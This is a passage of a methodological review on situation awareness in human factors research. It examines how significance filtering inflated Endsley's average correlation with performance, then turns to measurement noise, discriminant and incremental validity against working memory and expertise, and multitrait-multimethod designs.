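In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reexamined the 46 papers to see how much the omissions mattered. They kept the 38 papers that reported usable correlations and whose awareness measure appeared in at least one other paper. Endsley's method would have excluded 124 of the 241 correlations in these papers (51 per cent) because they were too weak or in the wrong direction. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241, using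 a statistical model that allows for several results coming from the same people, the average correlation fell to 0.29.

### How the filter raises the average

Suppose the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.29, and a researcher tests 24 drivers, the median sample size in the 38 papers. Her result will vary by chance around 0.29, but with that sample size it must exceed about 0.34 to be significant. A result of exactly 0.29 would fall short and count only as marginal, for which the threshold is about 0.27.

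A single test in this situation has a 41 per cent chance of being significant and a 59 per cent chance of not being significant. But the typical paper reported three correlations for each awareness measure. If the three tests are independent, the chance that none is significant is 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.59, or about 21 per cent. The paper therefore has a 79 per cent chance of containing at least one significant result and receiving full marks. With six tests, the chance is about 96 per cent. Results from the same people are usually related, so the real figures would be somewhat lower, but Endsley's 89 per cent is still roughly what we should expect from a true correlation of 0.29.

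The 89 per cent is still evidence of some relation between awareness and performance. If the two were unrelated, only about 14 per cent of papers with three tests would contain a significant positive result. Researchers would have had to hide a great many failures to raise that figure to 89 per cent.

The average of 0.46 is less informative. Here is roughly what happens to correlations from studies of 24 people when a reviewer keeps only the significant and marginal ones:

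| True correlation | Share of results kept | Average of the results kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.36 |
| 0.29 | 55% | 0.43 |
| 0.46 | 85% | 0.50 |

Even if the true correlation were zero, the results that passed the filter would average 0.36, because nothing below 0.27 can pass. The filter could easily produce Endsley's 0.46 from a much weaker relation, especially since true correlations differ between studies and the stronger ones are more likely to pass.

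The filter also repeats the mistake of the investigator who infers lost awareness from the collision. Endsley's method treats a correlation as relevant if it is high and irrelevant if it is low, so a low correlation can never count against the theory, though she may well be right that some kinds of awareness are irrelevant to some kinds of performance. A relation in the wrong direction can't count against the theory either, because her method scores a significant negative result the same as no relation. Older methods of counting votes for and against a hypothesis would subtract a point for it.

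### Problems with the lower figure

The average of 0.29 may still be too high. Bakdash and colleagues could include only the correlations that papers reported in enough detail. In 14 of the papers, they found 139 more correlations that the original researchers had clearly tested but either left out or described only as "not significant". If those 139 averaged 0.10, for example, a simple average of all 380 correlations would be about 0.22. Including studies that were never published in a journal would probably lower it further.

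Some of the 241 correlations are also unsound. Seventy-nine come from ten papers in which researchers treated repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. In one, they tested ten participants but analysed the data as though there had been 54, and reported a correlation of 0.32 as clearly significant. With ten people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than a third of the time. Bakdash and colleagues knew about these errors but kept the results so that they could compare their average with Endsley's. That is reasonable for a critique of her method, but it makes 0.29 a poor estimate of the true relation.

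Several of the same researchers carried out their own systematic search to get a better estimate. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 correlations from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness, and found an average of 0.26. A preliminary version, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), had found an average of 0.24 from 492 correlations, so the estimate changed little when more correlations were included.

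| Synthesis | Results averaged | Average correlation | Range for individual true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Significant and marginal results only | 0.46 | Not given |
| Bakdash and colleagues, reanalysis of Endsley's papers | 241 from 38 papers | 0.29 | −0.19 to 0.66 |
| Bakdash and colleagues, preliminary search | 492 from 38 papers | 0.24 | −0.20 to 0.60 |
| Bakdash and colleagues, full search | 678 from 77 papers | 0.26 | −0.15 to 0.60 |

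All three lower estimates come from overlapping teams, most of whose members worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, so a later review by a separate group is a useful check. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (Yuan, Zhao and Jia, 2026) covered 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and confirmed that awareness and performance are positively related, describing the association as moderate. Not all of its 265 correlations involve performance, because it also examined seven factors that might affect awareness. Psychologists usually use "moderate" for correlations of around 0.3, but the word is too vague to settle whether the average is nearer to 0.26 or 0.46.

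### One average for very different tasks

The last column of the table, which matters as much as the averages, gives the 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation of a single further study should fall. Pooling hundreds of results leaves little uncertainty about the average, but it does not reduce the differences between tasks, which the interval also reflects.

If the true correlations follow a bell curve, the interval from −0.15 to 0.60 implies that about one in ten is below zero and about one in seven is above 0.46. Awareness scores therefore probably predict performance as well as Endsley says in some tasks. In others, people who score higher probably do slightly worse, perhaps because answering the questions well takes attention needed for the job.

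A hospital that wants to use an awareness test for its anaesthetists therefore can't rely on the correlation of 0.26, let alone a higher figure from a study of pilots. It has to measure how well the test predicts performance in its own operating theatres, and it can't assume that a result for one outcome will hold for another. In the 38 papers that Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed, the true correlations varied mostly between papers (standard deviation 0.21), but also within them (0.11).

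### What a correlation of 0.26 is good for

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. With the correlation of 0.26 that Bakdash and colleagues found, awareness scores account for about 7 per cent of the variance in performance. With Endsley's figure of 0.46, they account for about 21 per cent, three times as much.

The difference looks smaller in a practical decision. Suppose an employer has 1,000 trainees and keeps the 500 with the highest awareness scores. If the correlation with later performance is 0.26 and both sets of scores are bell-shaped, about 58 per cent of those she keeps will perform in the top half of all trainees. With a correlation of 0.46, about 65 per cent will. Random selection would give 50 per cent, so using the test would get her about 42 more top-half performers in the first case and 76 more in the second. In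 both cases, many of the trainees she keeps would still perform below average.

Explained variance can also make a useful relation sound trivial. In the invented simulator runs, drivers with low awareness crashed twice as often as drivers with high awareness, yet the correlation was only 0.22, which means awareness explained about 5% of the variance in crashes. An airline would want to know about a factor associated with twice as many serious errors, even if most pilots with that factor made none.

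Bakdash and colleagues conclude that awareness scores predict performance weakly on average and that major theories may need revising. This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls awareness critical to performance and then measures it with a procedure that predicts 7 per cent of the variance. The findings less clearly refute Endsley's "probabilistic link", because she never said how strong the link should be. They would count heavily against her if she had predicted an average correlation of at least 0.4 before anyone pooled the results.

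### Whether better measurement would help

Low correlations may also result from poor measurement. A quiz with few questions gives a noisy measure of awareness, one short drive gives a noisy measure of performance, and noise in either weakens the observed correlation. Suppose the underlying correlation is 0.44 and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the quiz and 0.7 for the performance measure, where 1 means no random error. The expected correlation is then 0.44 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or about 0.26.

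What people know might matter more for performance than short quizzes can show. This is an argument for the construct on the representational reading of awareness scores, but not on the operational reading. An employer who uses the quiz has to accept its errors, so the correlation that matters to her is the one she observes.

De Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, collected individual studies of SAGAT that show how much the results vary:

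| Task | People tested | Correlation of SAGAT with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical task | 16 | 0.81 |
| Military planning | 20 | 0.66 |
| Avoiding crashes in a driving simulator | 190 | 0.44 |
| Handling emergencies in a flight simulator | 41 | 0.41 |
| Missile control | 42 | Not significant |
| Control room operation | 36 | Not significant |

The two highest correlations come from the two smallest groups, and a correlation of 0.81 among 16 people is compatible with a true value of about 0.5. The nonsignificant results are also hard to interpret. With 36 people, a correlation must reach about 0.33 to be significant on the usual two-tailed test, so the test would usually miss a true correlation of 0.26.

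The driving study, by Leo Gugerty in 1997, is the most informative of the six. It had the most participants, and Gugerty averaged each driver's scores over at least 84 trials, which removes much of the noise. De Winter and colleagues suggest that this averaging may explain why the correlation was fairly strong. If they are right, researchers who want to know whether awareness predicts performance would learn more by testing each person many more times than by running more studies with a dozen questions each.

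Some correlations are high because the two tests measure similar things. In a 2004 study by McGowan and Banbury, SAGAT scores correlated at 0.56 with scores on a test of anticipating hazards on the road. De Winter and colleagues point out that SAGAT's questions about what will happen next are very close to a test of hazard anticipation. Agreement between two tests of foresight does not show that people with more foresight drive better.

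### An experiment with eye movements

In the same paper, De Winter and colleagues compared a freeze-and-ask test with a record of where people look. They showed 86 students at a Dutch technical university seven 90-second videos of six dials with moving pointers. The students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold, and their performance score was the percentage of crossings at which they did so within half a second. Their visual sampling score was the percentage of crossings for which an eye tracker recorded them looking at the correct dial within half a second of the crossing.

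After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew on paper where each pointer had been. A drawing counted as correct if it put the pointer on the right side of the threshold, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The students averaged 57.7 per cent. When asked which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17.1 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance (16.7 per cent with six dials).

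In this task, the visual sampling score correlated with performance at 0.78 across the students, compared with 0.20 for the freeze scores. De Winter and colleagues take this as support for measuring awareness with eye movements, which doesn't require anyone to stop work or remember anything.

But the comparison favors the visual sampling score, which came from about 600 crossings per student, while the freeze score came from only 42 drawings. At this level of accuracy, random variation in 42 answers would by itself give the students' scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 8.6, so chance could account for nearly four-fifths of the variance between students. A score with so little real variation can't correlate strongly with anything. When de Winter and colleagues analyzed single crossings instead of each student's averages, the correlation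 between looking and responding fell from 0.78 to 0.31.

The task also gave the students little reason to remember the dials. The pointers moved at random and represented nothing, whereas an operator watching the water level in a tank knows what a low reading means and why it matters. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that people would probably answer such questions better when doing meaningful work.

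The eye measure is also very close to the performance it predicts, since looking at a dial as its pointer crosses the line is very nearly part of noticing that it has crossed. De Winter and colleagues criticize measures that define awareness as good performance. Their own measure avoids this, since students could look and still not respond, and they did not press the bar in time at 39 per cent of the crossings where they looked. But it comes close, because both scores cover the same crossings within the same second. The researchers say future work should test whether eye movements predict later performance, which would be much more persuasive.

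In an equivalent test of a motorway driver, a researcher would record whether she checks the ramp on ten journeys and then see how she handles a merging van on the eleventh. If the researcher instead recorded her glancing at the ramp and braking for the van in the same second, both records would measure the same success.

### Whether pooling misses the point

The argument over the averages is now part of a wider dispute over whether human factors is in decline. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, wrote that the field's main constructs have little predictive value. They cited Bakdash and colleagues as evidence that awareness scores correlate "only moderately" with performance once one allows for selective reporting. They complained that researchers had turned measurements of whether an operator understands the situation into a construct that looks more coherent and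 predictive than it is, though they did not object to finding out what an operator understands.

Endsley and Sasangohar accused their critics of cherry-picking. They objected that Bakdash and colleagues had not considered which kinds of awareness should be related to which kinds of performance, and that de Winter and Eisma had ignored Endsley's review. They then repeated the figures of 89 per cent and 0.46 without answering the criticism that the method behind them leaves out unfavourable results.

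Their objection to pooling is reasonable in principle. Suppose that in half of all comparisons the questions are relevant to the outcome and the true correlation is 0.46, while in the other half they aren't and it is zero. The average would be 0.23, which would greatly understate how much awareness matters where it is relevant.

The existing results allow a rough check. If each paper contained such a mixture, the true correlations within a paper would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, but Bakdash and colleagues estimated 0.11. If the average correlation were 0.29 and half the comparisons were relevant, a standard deviation of 0.11 would imply correlations of about 0.40 for the relevant comparisons and 0.18 for the irrelevant ones. If only a fifth were relevant, the correlations would be about 0.51 and 0.24.

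So relevant knowledge could predict performance quite well, as the defence claims. But on either assumption, knowledge irrelevant to the outcome would still correlate with it at around 0.2, and Endsley and Sasangohar's argument doesn't explain why. The calculation also favours their argument, because it assumes that relevance is the only reason results within a paper differ. But it can't detect papers in which none of the questions suited the outcome, and these might account for some of the larger differences between papers.

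In their reply, de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, conceded more than they had the year before, accepting that awareness measures predict task performance. The average correlation is 0.26, which they say might approach 0.50 in ideal conditions, such as many repeated trials. But they deny that this makes the construct valid, because self-ratings of almost anything, including workload and self-confidence, tend to correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5. They suspect that "low SA" may be hard to tell apart from being distracted or forgetful.

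They add that how awareness is measured seems to make no difference to how well it predicts performance, and that a single self-rating predicts about as well as a full SAGAT quiz. This is awkward for Endsley, who has good reasons for thinking that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than knowledge. If a measure of confidence predicts performance as well as a measure of knowledge does, then a correlation of 0.26 is poor evidence that knowledge is what matters. The two measures might still predict different parts of performance, but an average correlation for each can't show whether they do.

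### Deciding what is relevant in advance

Endsley and Sasangohar's defence would be much stronger if researchers decided which questions were relevant before seeing the correlations. They can do this by preregistering a study, which means publishing their predictions and method of analysis before they collect data.

Suppose researchers preregister a driving study with two sets of questions, one about vehicles on the entry ramp and one about the car in front. They predict that scores on the first set will correlate with safe merging, and scores on the second with keeping a safe distance. They also predict that each set's scores will correlate weakly, if at all, with the other outcome. They publish all four correlations, whatever the results.

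If the two matched correlations were about 0.45 and the two mismatched ones about 0.10, Endsley and Sasangohar would be right that pooling hides a strong relation. Designers could then expect knowledge of the ramp to predict safe merging in particular. If the matched correlations were as low as the others, the researchers would have to give up the claim that relevance explains the low average, at least for motorway driving.

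The study would have to be far larger than usual. Detecting a correlation of 0.26 with 80 per cent power and the usual two-tailed test takes about 114 people, nearly five times the median sample in the papers that Bakdash and colleagues reanalysed. Telling a correlation of 0.40 from one of 0.18 takes about 270 people per group if the two correlations come from separate groups. Simulators are expensive, so several laboratories would probably have to share the work and use the same questions.

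A cheaper test could use existing results. Bakdash and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could recruit experts in each task, show them the questions and outcomes without the correlations, and ask them to judge which pairs belong together. Someone else could then compare the average correlation for the pairs the experts chose with that for the rest. Some experts would remember the original studies, and the researchers would have to leave out papers that don't print their questions. But this would test the defence on hundreds of results, and Endsley could help write the experts' instructions.

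The matched and mismatched correlations might also all be about equally high. In the driving study, drivers who knew more about the ramp would then keep a safer distance from the car in front as reliably as they merged safely. The scores would help pick out good drivers, but they would probably reflect something general about those drivers, such as experience or a good memory, more than what they knew about the van.

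## Testing whether awareness differs from attention, working memory and expertise

Psychologists were testing memory, attention and expertise before anyone wrote about situation awareness. If an awareness quiz only measures one of these again, its average correlation of 0.26 with performance may be real, but the older concept explains it.

Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure captures something distinct from established constructs. Incremental validity is the predictive power that a measure adds to that of measures already in use. A correlation with performance can't establish either. Suppose a researcher gives 200 drivers a standard working memory test, labels the scores "situation awareness" and compares them with the drivers' crash records. The correlation will be the same as if she had labeled the scores "working memory".

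*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made discriminant validity a standard requirement. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "one cannot define without implying distinctions." They pointed out that a test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else, although researchers usually worry that their correlations are too low.

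Their classic case is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising people's mental states. These parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of an ordinary intelligence test that used different kinds of question. The scores gave no sign of a separate ability, even though social intelligence sounded plausible and the questions looked suitable.

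### Distracted, forgetful or unaware

De Winter and Eisma suspect that situation awareness is a case of construct proliferation, the habit of giving a new name to an old idea and then correlating it with outcomes. They cite a 2010 paper by Huy Le and colleagues, who found that job satisfaction and commitment to one's employer were almost indistinguishable after correcting for measurement error. De Winter and Eisma want researchers to distinguish low awareness from distraction, forgetfulness and the belief that one could have done a better job.

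The comparison with self-doubt is a fair criticism of self-ratings such as SART, which seem to reflect confidence more than knowledge, but a weaker criticism of questions with checkable answers.

Defenders, including Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2008, answer the rest of the charge by separating capacities from knowledge. Attention and working memory are general capacities that a driver takes from one road to the next, while awareness is what she knows about this road now. Her working memory is about the same at 8.05 as at 8.00, but she may have lost track of the van in between. Calling her "forgetful" also leaves out what she forgot, and it matters a good deal whether that was the van or the last speed sign.

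It makes more sense to treat distraction as one cause of low awareness than as another name for it, although the two are harder to separate because both come and go. A driver who checked the lorry ten seconds ago may still know it is beside her while she watches the ramp, so knowledge can outlast attention. And if a wall hides the van, an attentive driver with an excellent memory won't know about it. Expertise also differs from awareness, since a veteran driver in thick fog may know very little about the traffic around her.

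This answer is convincing as a definition, but researchers don't always keep to it. Uhlarik and Comerford cite a 1992 definition by Wickens himself, in which situation awareness is the ability to mentally access relevant information about a flight as it unfolds. A pilot takes an ability from one flight to the next. Many studies also add up each person's answers over a whole session and then compare people. The total shows how well a driver usually keeps track of traffic, but not when she lost track of the van and found it again. That may be useful to know, but it could easily reflect her working memory or experience.

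### What awareness adds to a forecast

Suppose an employer gives applicants a working memory test that correlates at 0.40 (an invented figure) with how well they later drive, and so explains 16 per cent of the variance in performance. The employer is considering adding an awareness quiz that correlates with performance at 0.26. How much the quiz would improve the prediction depends on how closely it correlates with the memory test.

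If the quiz and the memory test correlate at 0.50, working memory alone would make the quiz correlate with performance at 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.20. That leaves only 0.06 of the quiz's 0.26 correlation with performance. Squaring 0.06 and dividing by 1 − 0.50² gives the added variance, which is 0.0036 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.5 per cent. If the quiz and the memory test correlate at only 0.10, far more is left over.

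| Correlation of quiz with memory test | Correlation with performance expected from memory alone | Left over | Variance the quiz adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 4.9% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.5% |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0 | 0% |

The quiz predicts performance equally well in every row, but its value to this employer ranges from worthwhile to none. The small gain would also be very hard to detect, because a study would need roughly 1,400 people for an 80 per cent chance of finding an extra 0.5 per cent, compared with about 130 for an extra 5 per cent.

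Burgoyne and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention control, working memory and reasoning tests improved on the scores that the US military already uses to select trainees. Among student air traffic controllers, attention control uniquely explained 9.1 per cent of the variance in course results, compared with 5.2 per cent for the standard qualification test. Among student naval aviators, the gains were small and not significant. So a test that is valuable in one job may be nearly useless in another. Researchers also now have to judge an awareness quiz against better attention tests than those available in the 1990s.

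*Does situation awareness add to the validity of cognitive tests?* (Durso, Bleckley and Dattel, 2006) is still the most direct test of incremental validity. The researchers used a simple air traffic simulation that the US Federal Aviation Administration had developed for choosing controllers, in which people steer aircraft symbols to exits and airports while keeping them apart. They first predicted three measures of performance from a large battery of tests, including tests of intelligence, working memory, spatial memory and personality, then added awareness scores to see whether the predictions improved.

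They did improve when the awareness scores came from SPAM, in which people answer questions while they work. When the researchers asked the same questions off line, as in SAGAT, the answers added nothing for two performance measures and 2 per cent for the third.

The SPAM result is the best evidence that an awareness measure can add something, because SPAM improved on such a broad battery. But if SPAM and SAGAT both measured what people knew about the same aircraft, both should have helped. *Effects of Working Memory, Attention, and Expertise on Pilots' Situation Awareness* (Çak, 2011) attributes the difference to the overlap between off-line scores and working memory, which was already in the battery. That explanation is reasonable, and it weakens the case for using SAGAT to select staff.

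SPAM may have added a measure of whether people knew where to look, or only of how busy and quick they were. A researcher could test this by mixing in questions that have nothing to do with aircraft, such as "What is seven plus five?" If reply times to the sums predicted performance as well as reply times to the aircraft questions did, SPAM would be measuring workload or general quickness.

SAGAT's poor results here are consistent with its good record at detecting differences between displays. A better display can raise everyone's score on a freeze quiz even if, among people using the same display, those with the best memories score highest.

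### Whether awareness is expertise

*Prediction of Situational Awareness in F-15 Pilots* (Carretta, Perry and Ree, 1996) gives some support to Crane's claim that situation awareness is simply expertise. The researchers collected ratings of 171 American fighter pilots' situation awareness from their supervisors and fellow pilots, and gave the pilots a battery of tests. The raters agreed so closely that a single combined score captured 92.5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The best predictor of that score was the number of hours a pilot had flown in the F-15. General cognitive ability, measured with tests of working memory, spatial reasoning and divided attention, also predicted the score after the researchers controlled for flying hours, but personality and coordination did not.

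Situation awareness, as those supervisors and pilots rated it, overlaps heavily with experience. But nobody asked the F-15 pilots what they knew at a particular moment in a flight. Squadron members know who the veterans are, so flying hours may have influenced the ratings directly, and raters may have agreed closely partly because they knew a pilot's reputation. The study is a good reason to distrust ratings as a measure of situation awareness in Endsley's sense, but it is much weaker evidence about whether knowledge of the situation is the same thing as expertise. It also didn't test whether the ratings predicted anything that flying hours and cognitive tests would have missed.

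Sohn and Doane (2004), in *Memory Processes of Flight Situation Awareness*, used tasks instead of ratings, and their results suggest a more complicated relation. They distinguished working memory from long-term working memory, which is the skill of organising familiar material in long-term memory so that it can be retrieved almost at once. Chess masters use this skill when they glance at a position from a real game and then reconstruct it, but they lose most of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random. Sohn and Doane found that spatial working memory best predicted novice pilots' performance on awareness tasks, while long-term working memory best predicted experts' performance.

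*New Measure of Complex Cognitive Abilities* (Doane, 2003) describes related experiments for the US Navy with 77 pilots, 52 of them Navy students and instructors. To measure working memory, Doane showed pilots a series of instruments and asked them to remember the tilt of the horizon and a number on each. To measure long-term working memory, she showed them two cockpits for 40 seconds, had them count backwards in threes and then asked for the instrument readings from one of the cockpits. Only some pairs of cockpits made sense as successive moments in a flight.

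In the awareness task, pilots read a target heading, altitude and airspeed, looked at a cockpit and chose the control movements that would reach the target. They then saw a later cockpit and judged whether the aircraft was on its way to the target. Scores on the tests of working memory and long-term working memory did not correlate. Experts and novices scored similarly on working memory, but experts scored higher on long-term working memory. Working memory predicted how often novices chose the wrong control movements, and long-term working memory predicted how accurately experts judged the later cockpit.

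These findings count against the view that awareness is just working memory, because if it were, the same memory test should have predicted both groups' scores. They fit Endsley's model, in which experience helps people work around the limits of working memory. But both studies are also consistent with the sceptical view that "awareness" refers to whichever memory skill a pilot relies on.

The tasks also limit what the results can show. Endsley's definition of awareness excludes decisions, such as choosing a control, so the novices' errors are not strictly errors of awareness. The test of long-term working memory is also very like a SAGAT freeze, because the pilot sees some instruments, loses sight of them and has to report their readings. Constructs proliferate when laboratories give different names to the results of nearly the same procedure, and here one laboratory could report a memory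 score and another an awareness score.

### Two kinds of question, two sets of abilities

Çak compared the two main ways of asking questions about situation awareness by having 36 pilots fly a demanding route in a Cessna simulator. The weather deteriorated, a planned stopping point was missing from the navigation display, and instruments failed one after another. The pilots answered 13 questions on paper during two freezes, with the displays hidden, and eight questions aloud while flying. Çak timed the correct spoken answers. About an hour after landing, the pilots took tests of working memory, divided attention and inhibition (the ability to suppress a habitual response). Çak measured experience as the number of hours a pilot had spent in that simulator.

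In the correlations below, a positive number means that pilots who did better on the test, or had more experience, also did better on the awareness questions.

| Ability or experience | Right answers during freezes | Speed of answers in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Divided attention | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Inhibition | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Hours in the simulator | 0.46 | 0.59 |

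Çak could explain 58 per cent of the variance in the freeze scores, most of it with working memory and experience. Experience, divided attention and inhibition explained about half of the variance in answering speed. Çak also cites a 2007 experiment by Gonzalez and Wimisberg, in which 36 volunteers ran a simulated water purification plant. There too, working memory predicted the scores only when the displays were hidden during the questions.

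A correlation of 0.74 is high enough that Çak asks whether freeze scores measure only working memory. He concludes that freeze scores and working memory scores overlap but are not the same, and that both kinds of awareness question are too simple to capture something as complex as situation awareness. If he is right about the questions, a defender can keep the construct but has to give up much of the evidence for it, because most of that evidence comes from questions like these.

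The link with working memory varies between groups. In *Exploring the Effects of Working Memory Capacity, Attention, and Expertise*, Özcan, Çakır and Say (2013) found that simulator pilots' awareness was associated with expertise and inhibition but not with working memory or divided attention. The difference is puzzling because these pilots had cognitive capacities and expertise similar to those of the professionals in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that simulator pilots practise less systematically. The 0.74 correlation may also be partly due to chance. With 36 people, it is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.55 to 0.86.

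The link may also depend on what the questions ask. Gutzwiller (2011) designed an experiment on how working memory affects awareness in novices. In his 2013 paper with Benjamin Clegg, working memory was related to projection, Endsley's third level, but not to perception. A difference like this between levels would make them look like real parts of the mind. It also suggests that projection, the level that sounds least like ordinary attention, may depend heavily on holding several facts in mind at once.

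None of these correlations can prove that awareness and working memory are identical, because Endsley's own model predicts that people with better working memory will be more aware. A correlation would count against her model if it were so close to the highest possible value that working memory explained all the variation in awareness.

### How noise makes one thing look like two

The highest possible correlation between two tests is usually well below 1, because every test contains random error. Two tests of exactly the same ability should correlate at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If an awareness quiz has a reliability of 0.5 and a memory test has one of 0.8, they should correlate at √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, if they measure the same ability. A researcher who forgot this would mistakenly take a correlation of 0.63 as evidence that awareness and memory are different.

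Çak's result is open to the same mistake. If his freeze questions had a reliability of 0.7 and his memory test 0.8, they would correlate at about 0.75 even if they measured the same ability, and he found 0.74. If both tests were nearly free of error, a correlation of 0.74 would mean that working memory left 45 per cent of the variance in freeze scores unexplained. Researchers who claim that situation awareness differs from working memory therefore need to report the reliability of both tests.

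Measurement noise can also create incremental validity. Suppose one ability correlates at 0.50 with performance, and a researcher measures it with two tests that each have a reliability of 0.6. Each test will correlate with performance at about 0.39, and the two will correlate with each other at 0.60. One test explains 15 per cent of the variance in performance, and the two together explain almost 19 per cent. The second test adds nearly four percentage points, although it measures nothing new, because two noisy tests together measure the ability more reliably than one.

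Those four points might be useful to an employer, and they would be enough if the scores were read operationally. But someone who had labelled the second test "situation awareness" could wrongly report that awareness predicts performance beyond memory. Durso, Bleckley and Dattel found a smaller gain, 2 per cent, for off-line questions. Their battery gives some protection against this error, because several tests of overlapping abilities together contain less noise than a single test, but it can't rule the error out.

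Many studies ask too few questions to show whether awareness differs from related abilities. *How Personality, Intelligence, and Working Memory Predict Situation Awareness and Flight Performance* (2019) tested 43 pilots on personality, reasoning and working memory before a 15-minute simulated flight. The design was sensible, but each pilot answered only six awareness questions. If those answers didn't correlate with working memory, the reason could be that awareness differs from memory or that six questions are too few to measure anything very well.

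### The study that would decide it

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design addresses several of these problems at once. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. They need more than one method because any score reflects both the trait and the way it is tested. A freeze quiz and a memory test may correlate because awareness depends on memory, or only because both make people recall things they can no longer see.

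In a study of drivers, the traits would be awareness, working memory, attention and expertise. One method could be recall, in which people answer after the material has disappeared, and the other could be timed replies while it is still there. Researchers would measure awareness with freeze questions and with SPAM. They would measure working memory by asking people to repeat a list of letters, and by timing how fast they decide whether one letter was in a list they had just learned. Attention and expertise would each need a similar pair of tests. The expertise questions could be about how merging vehicles usually behave, not the traffic on that particular drive.

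These invented correlations show how the results might differ:

| Scores compared | If awareness is separate | If it is working memory renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness by recall and awareness by timed reply | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Awareness by recall and working memory by timed reply | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Awareness by recall and working memory by recall | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Campbell and Fiske first require that different measures of the same trait agree to a useful degree. That agreement should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured in different ways, and preferably higher than that between different traits measured in the same way. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in much the same pattern whichever method researchers use. In the right-hand column, two measures of awareness agree no better than a measure of awareness and a measure of memory. Social intelligence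 failed in this way. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe confirmatory factor analysis, a more formal method that estimates how much the trait, the method and error each contribute to a score.

Nobody seems to have run this study for situation awareness, and de Winter and Eisma were still asking for such work in 2025. The nearest attempt is *The Measurement of Team Process* (1995), in which Brannick, Prince and colleagues had independent judges rate 51 military aircrews on six aspects of teamwork in two simulated missions. *Team Process Measurement and Implications for Training*, an earlier paper on what appear to be the same crews, lists the six as leadership, assertiveness, decision making, situation awareness, communication and adaptability.

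When Brannick and colleagues treated the judges as different methods, the judges agreed about each quality and distinguished it from the others. But two people watching the same flight use almost the same method, and Campbell and Fiske would regard their agreement as closer to reliability than to validity. Agreement was poor when Brannick and colleagues treated the two missions as different methods. The earlier paper had reached a more favorable conclusion about the comparison between tasks, finding evidence of validity along with some bias from the method.

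Brannick and colleagues explain the poor agreement between missions by saying that a single mission is too little to judge a crew by. This is simpler than attributing it to real changes in situation awareness. Awareness may reasonably vary between missions, because it is knowledge of a particular situation, but leadership and assertiveness should be more stable, and agreement was poor for the ratings generally. The study also did not measure attention, working memory or expertise, so it could not test whether situation awareness is just another name for one of them.

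*Measurement of Team Situation Awareness in Low Experience Level Aviators* (Prince, Ellis and colleagues, 2007) provides better evidence that different methods can agree. Instructors and observers rated the awareness of 41 two-person crews in a full simulator, and the same crews answered questions about their flight in a simpler trainer. The two scores correlated at 0.43, even though both the method and the scenario differed. But crews with more skill or better memories would probably do well on both, so without separate measures of skill and memory, the study can't show that the scores correlated because of awareness.

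Other comparisons are less encouraging. Salmon reports in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* that freeze questions, self-ratings and an interview method did not correlate significantly with one another in a planning task.

Çak measured the awareness of 36 pilots in two ways and also tested their other abilities. Freeze scores and answering speed correlated at only 0.28, which was not significant. If working memory were all that the two measures shared, they would correlate at about 0.25, the product of its correlations with each (0.74 × 0.34). If experience were all they shared, the correlation would be about 0.27 (0.46 × 0.59). Either could therefore account for nearly all the agreement between the two awareness scores. A sceptic would predict this result, but it is only suggestive because the sample was small and the two sets of questions covered different facts.

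In *Effects of working memory, attention, and expertise on pilots' situation awareness*, the published version of the study, Cak, Say and Misirlisoy (2020) take the low correlation as support for using both measures together, because each covers something the other misses. They may be right, but if the scores had agreed, researchers would have taken that as support too.

Even a large multitrait-multimethod study would only compare drivers with one another, whereas Endsley's definition is about what one driver knows from moment to moment. A fairer test would follow the same people through, say, 100 moments of driving each, and ask about the same vehicle, such as a van, with a timed question and a freeze question at nearly the same time. The researchers would need to vary the order, since the first question could give away the answer to the second. If a driver is slow to answer the timed question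 at the same moments when she gets the freeze question wrong, her working memory capacity and years of experience can't be the reason, because they don't change during the drive. Lapses of attention could be the reason, so the researchers would also have to record where she was looking and how quickly she reacted to something unrelated, such as a tone, and check whether the two answers were still related after accounting for these measures.

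## Testing whether improving awareness improves performance

People who score higher on awareness tests tend to perform somewhat better, with an average correlation of about 0.26. But designers and trainers usually need to know whether improving awareness causes better performance, for example whether telling a driver about the van will make her merge more safely. Some defenders of situation awareness also claim that designers can use awareness scores to diagnose problems in a system while everyone using it still performs well.

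Any of these claims can be true without the others. Quiz scores might predict collisions only because experienced drivers score higher and crash less, in which case showing drivers the answers on a display would not help them. And an engineer might use low scores to find a badly placed wall before it caused a collision, even if scores in ordinary traffic did not predict collisions.

### When something else moves both scores

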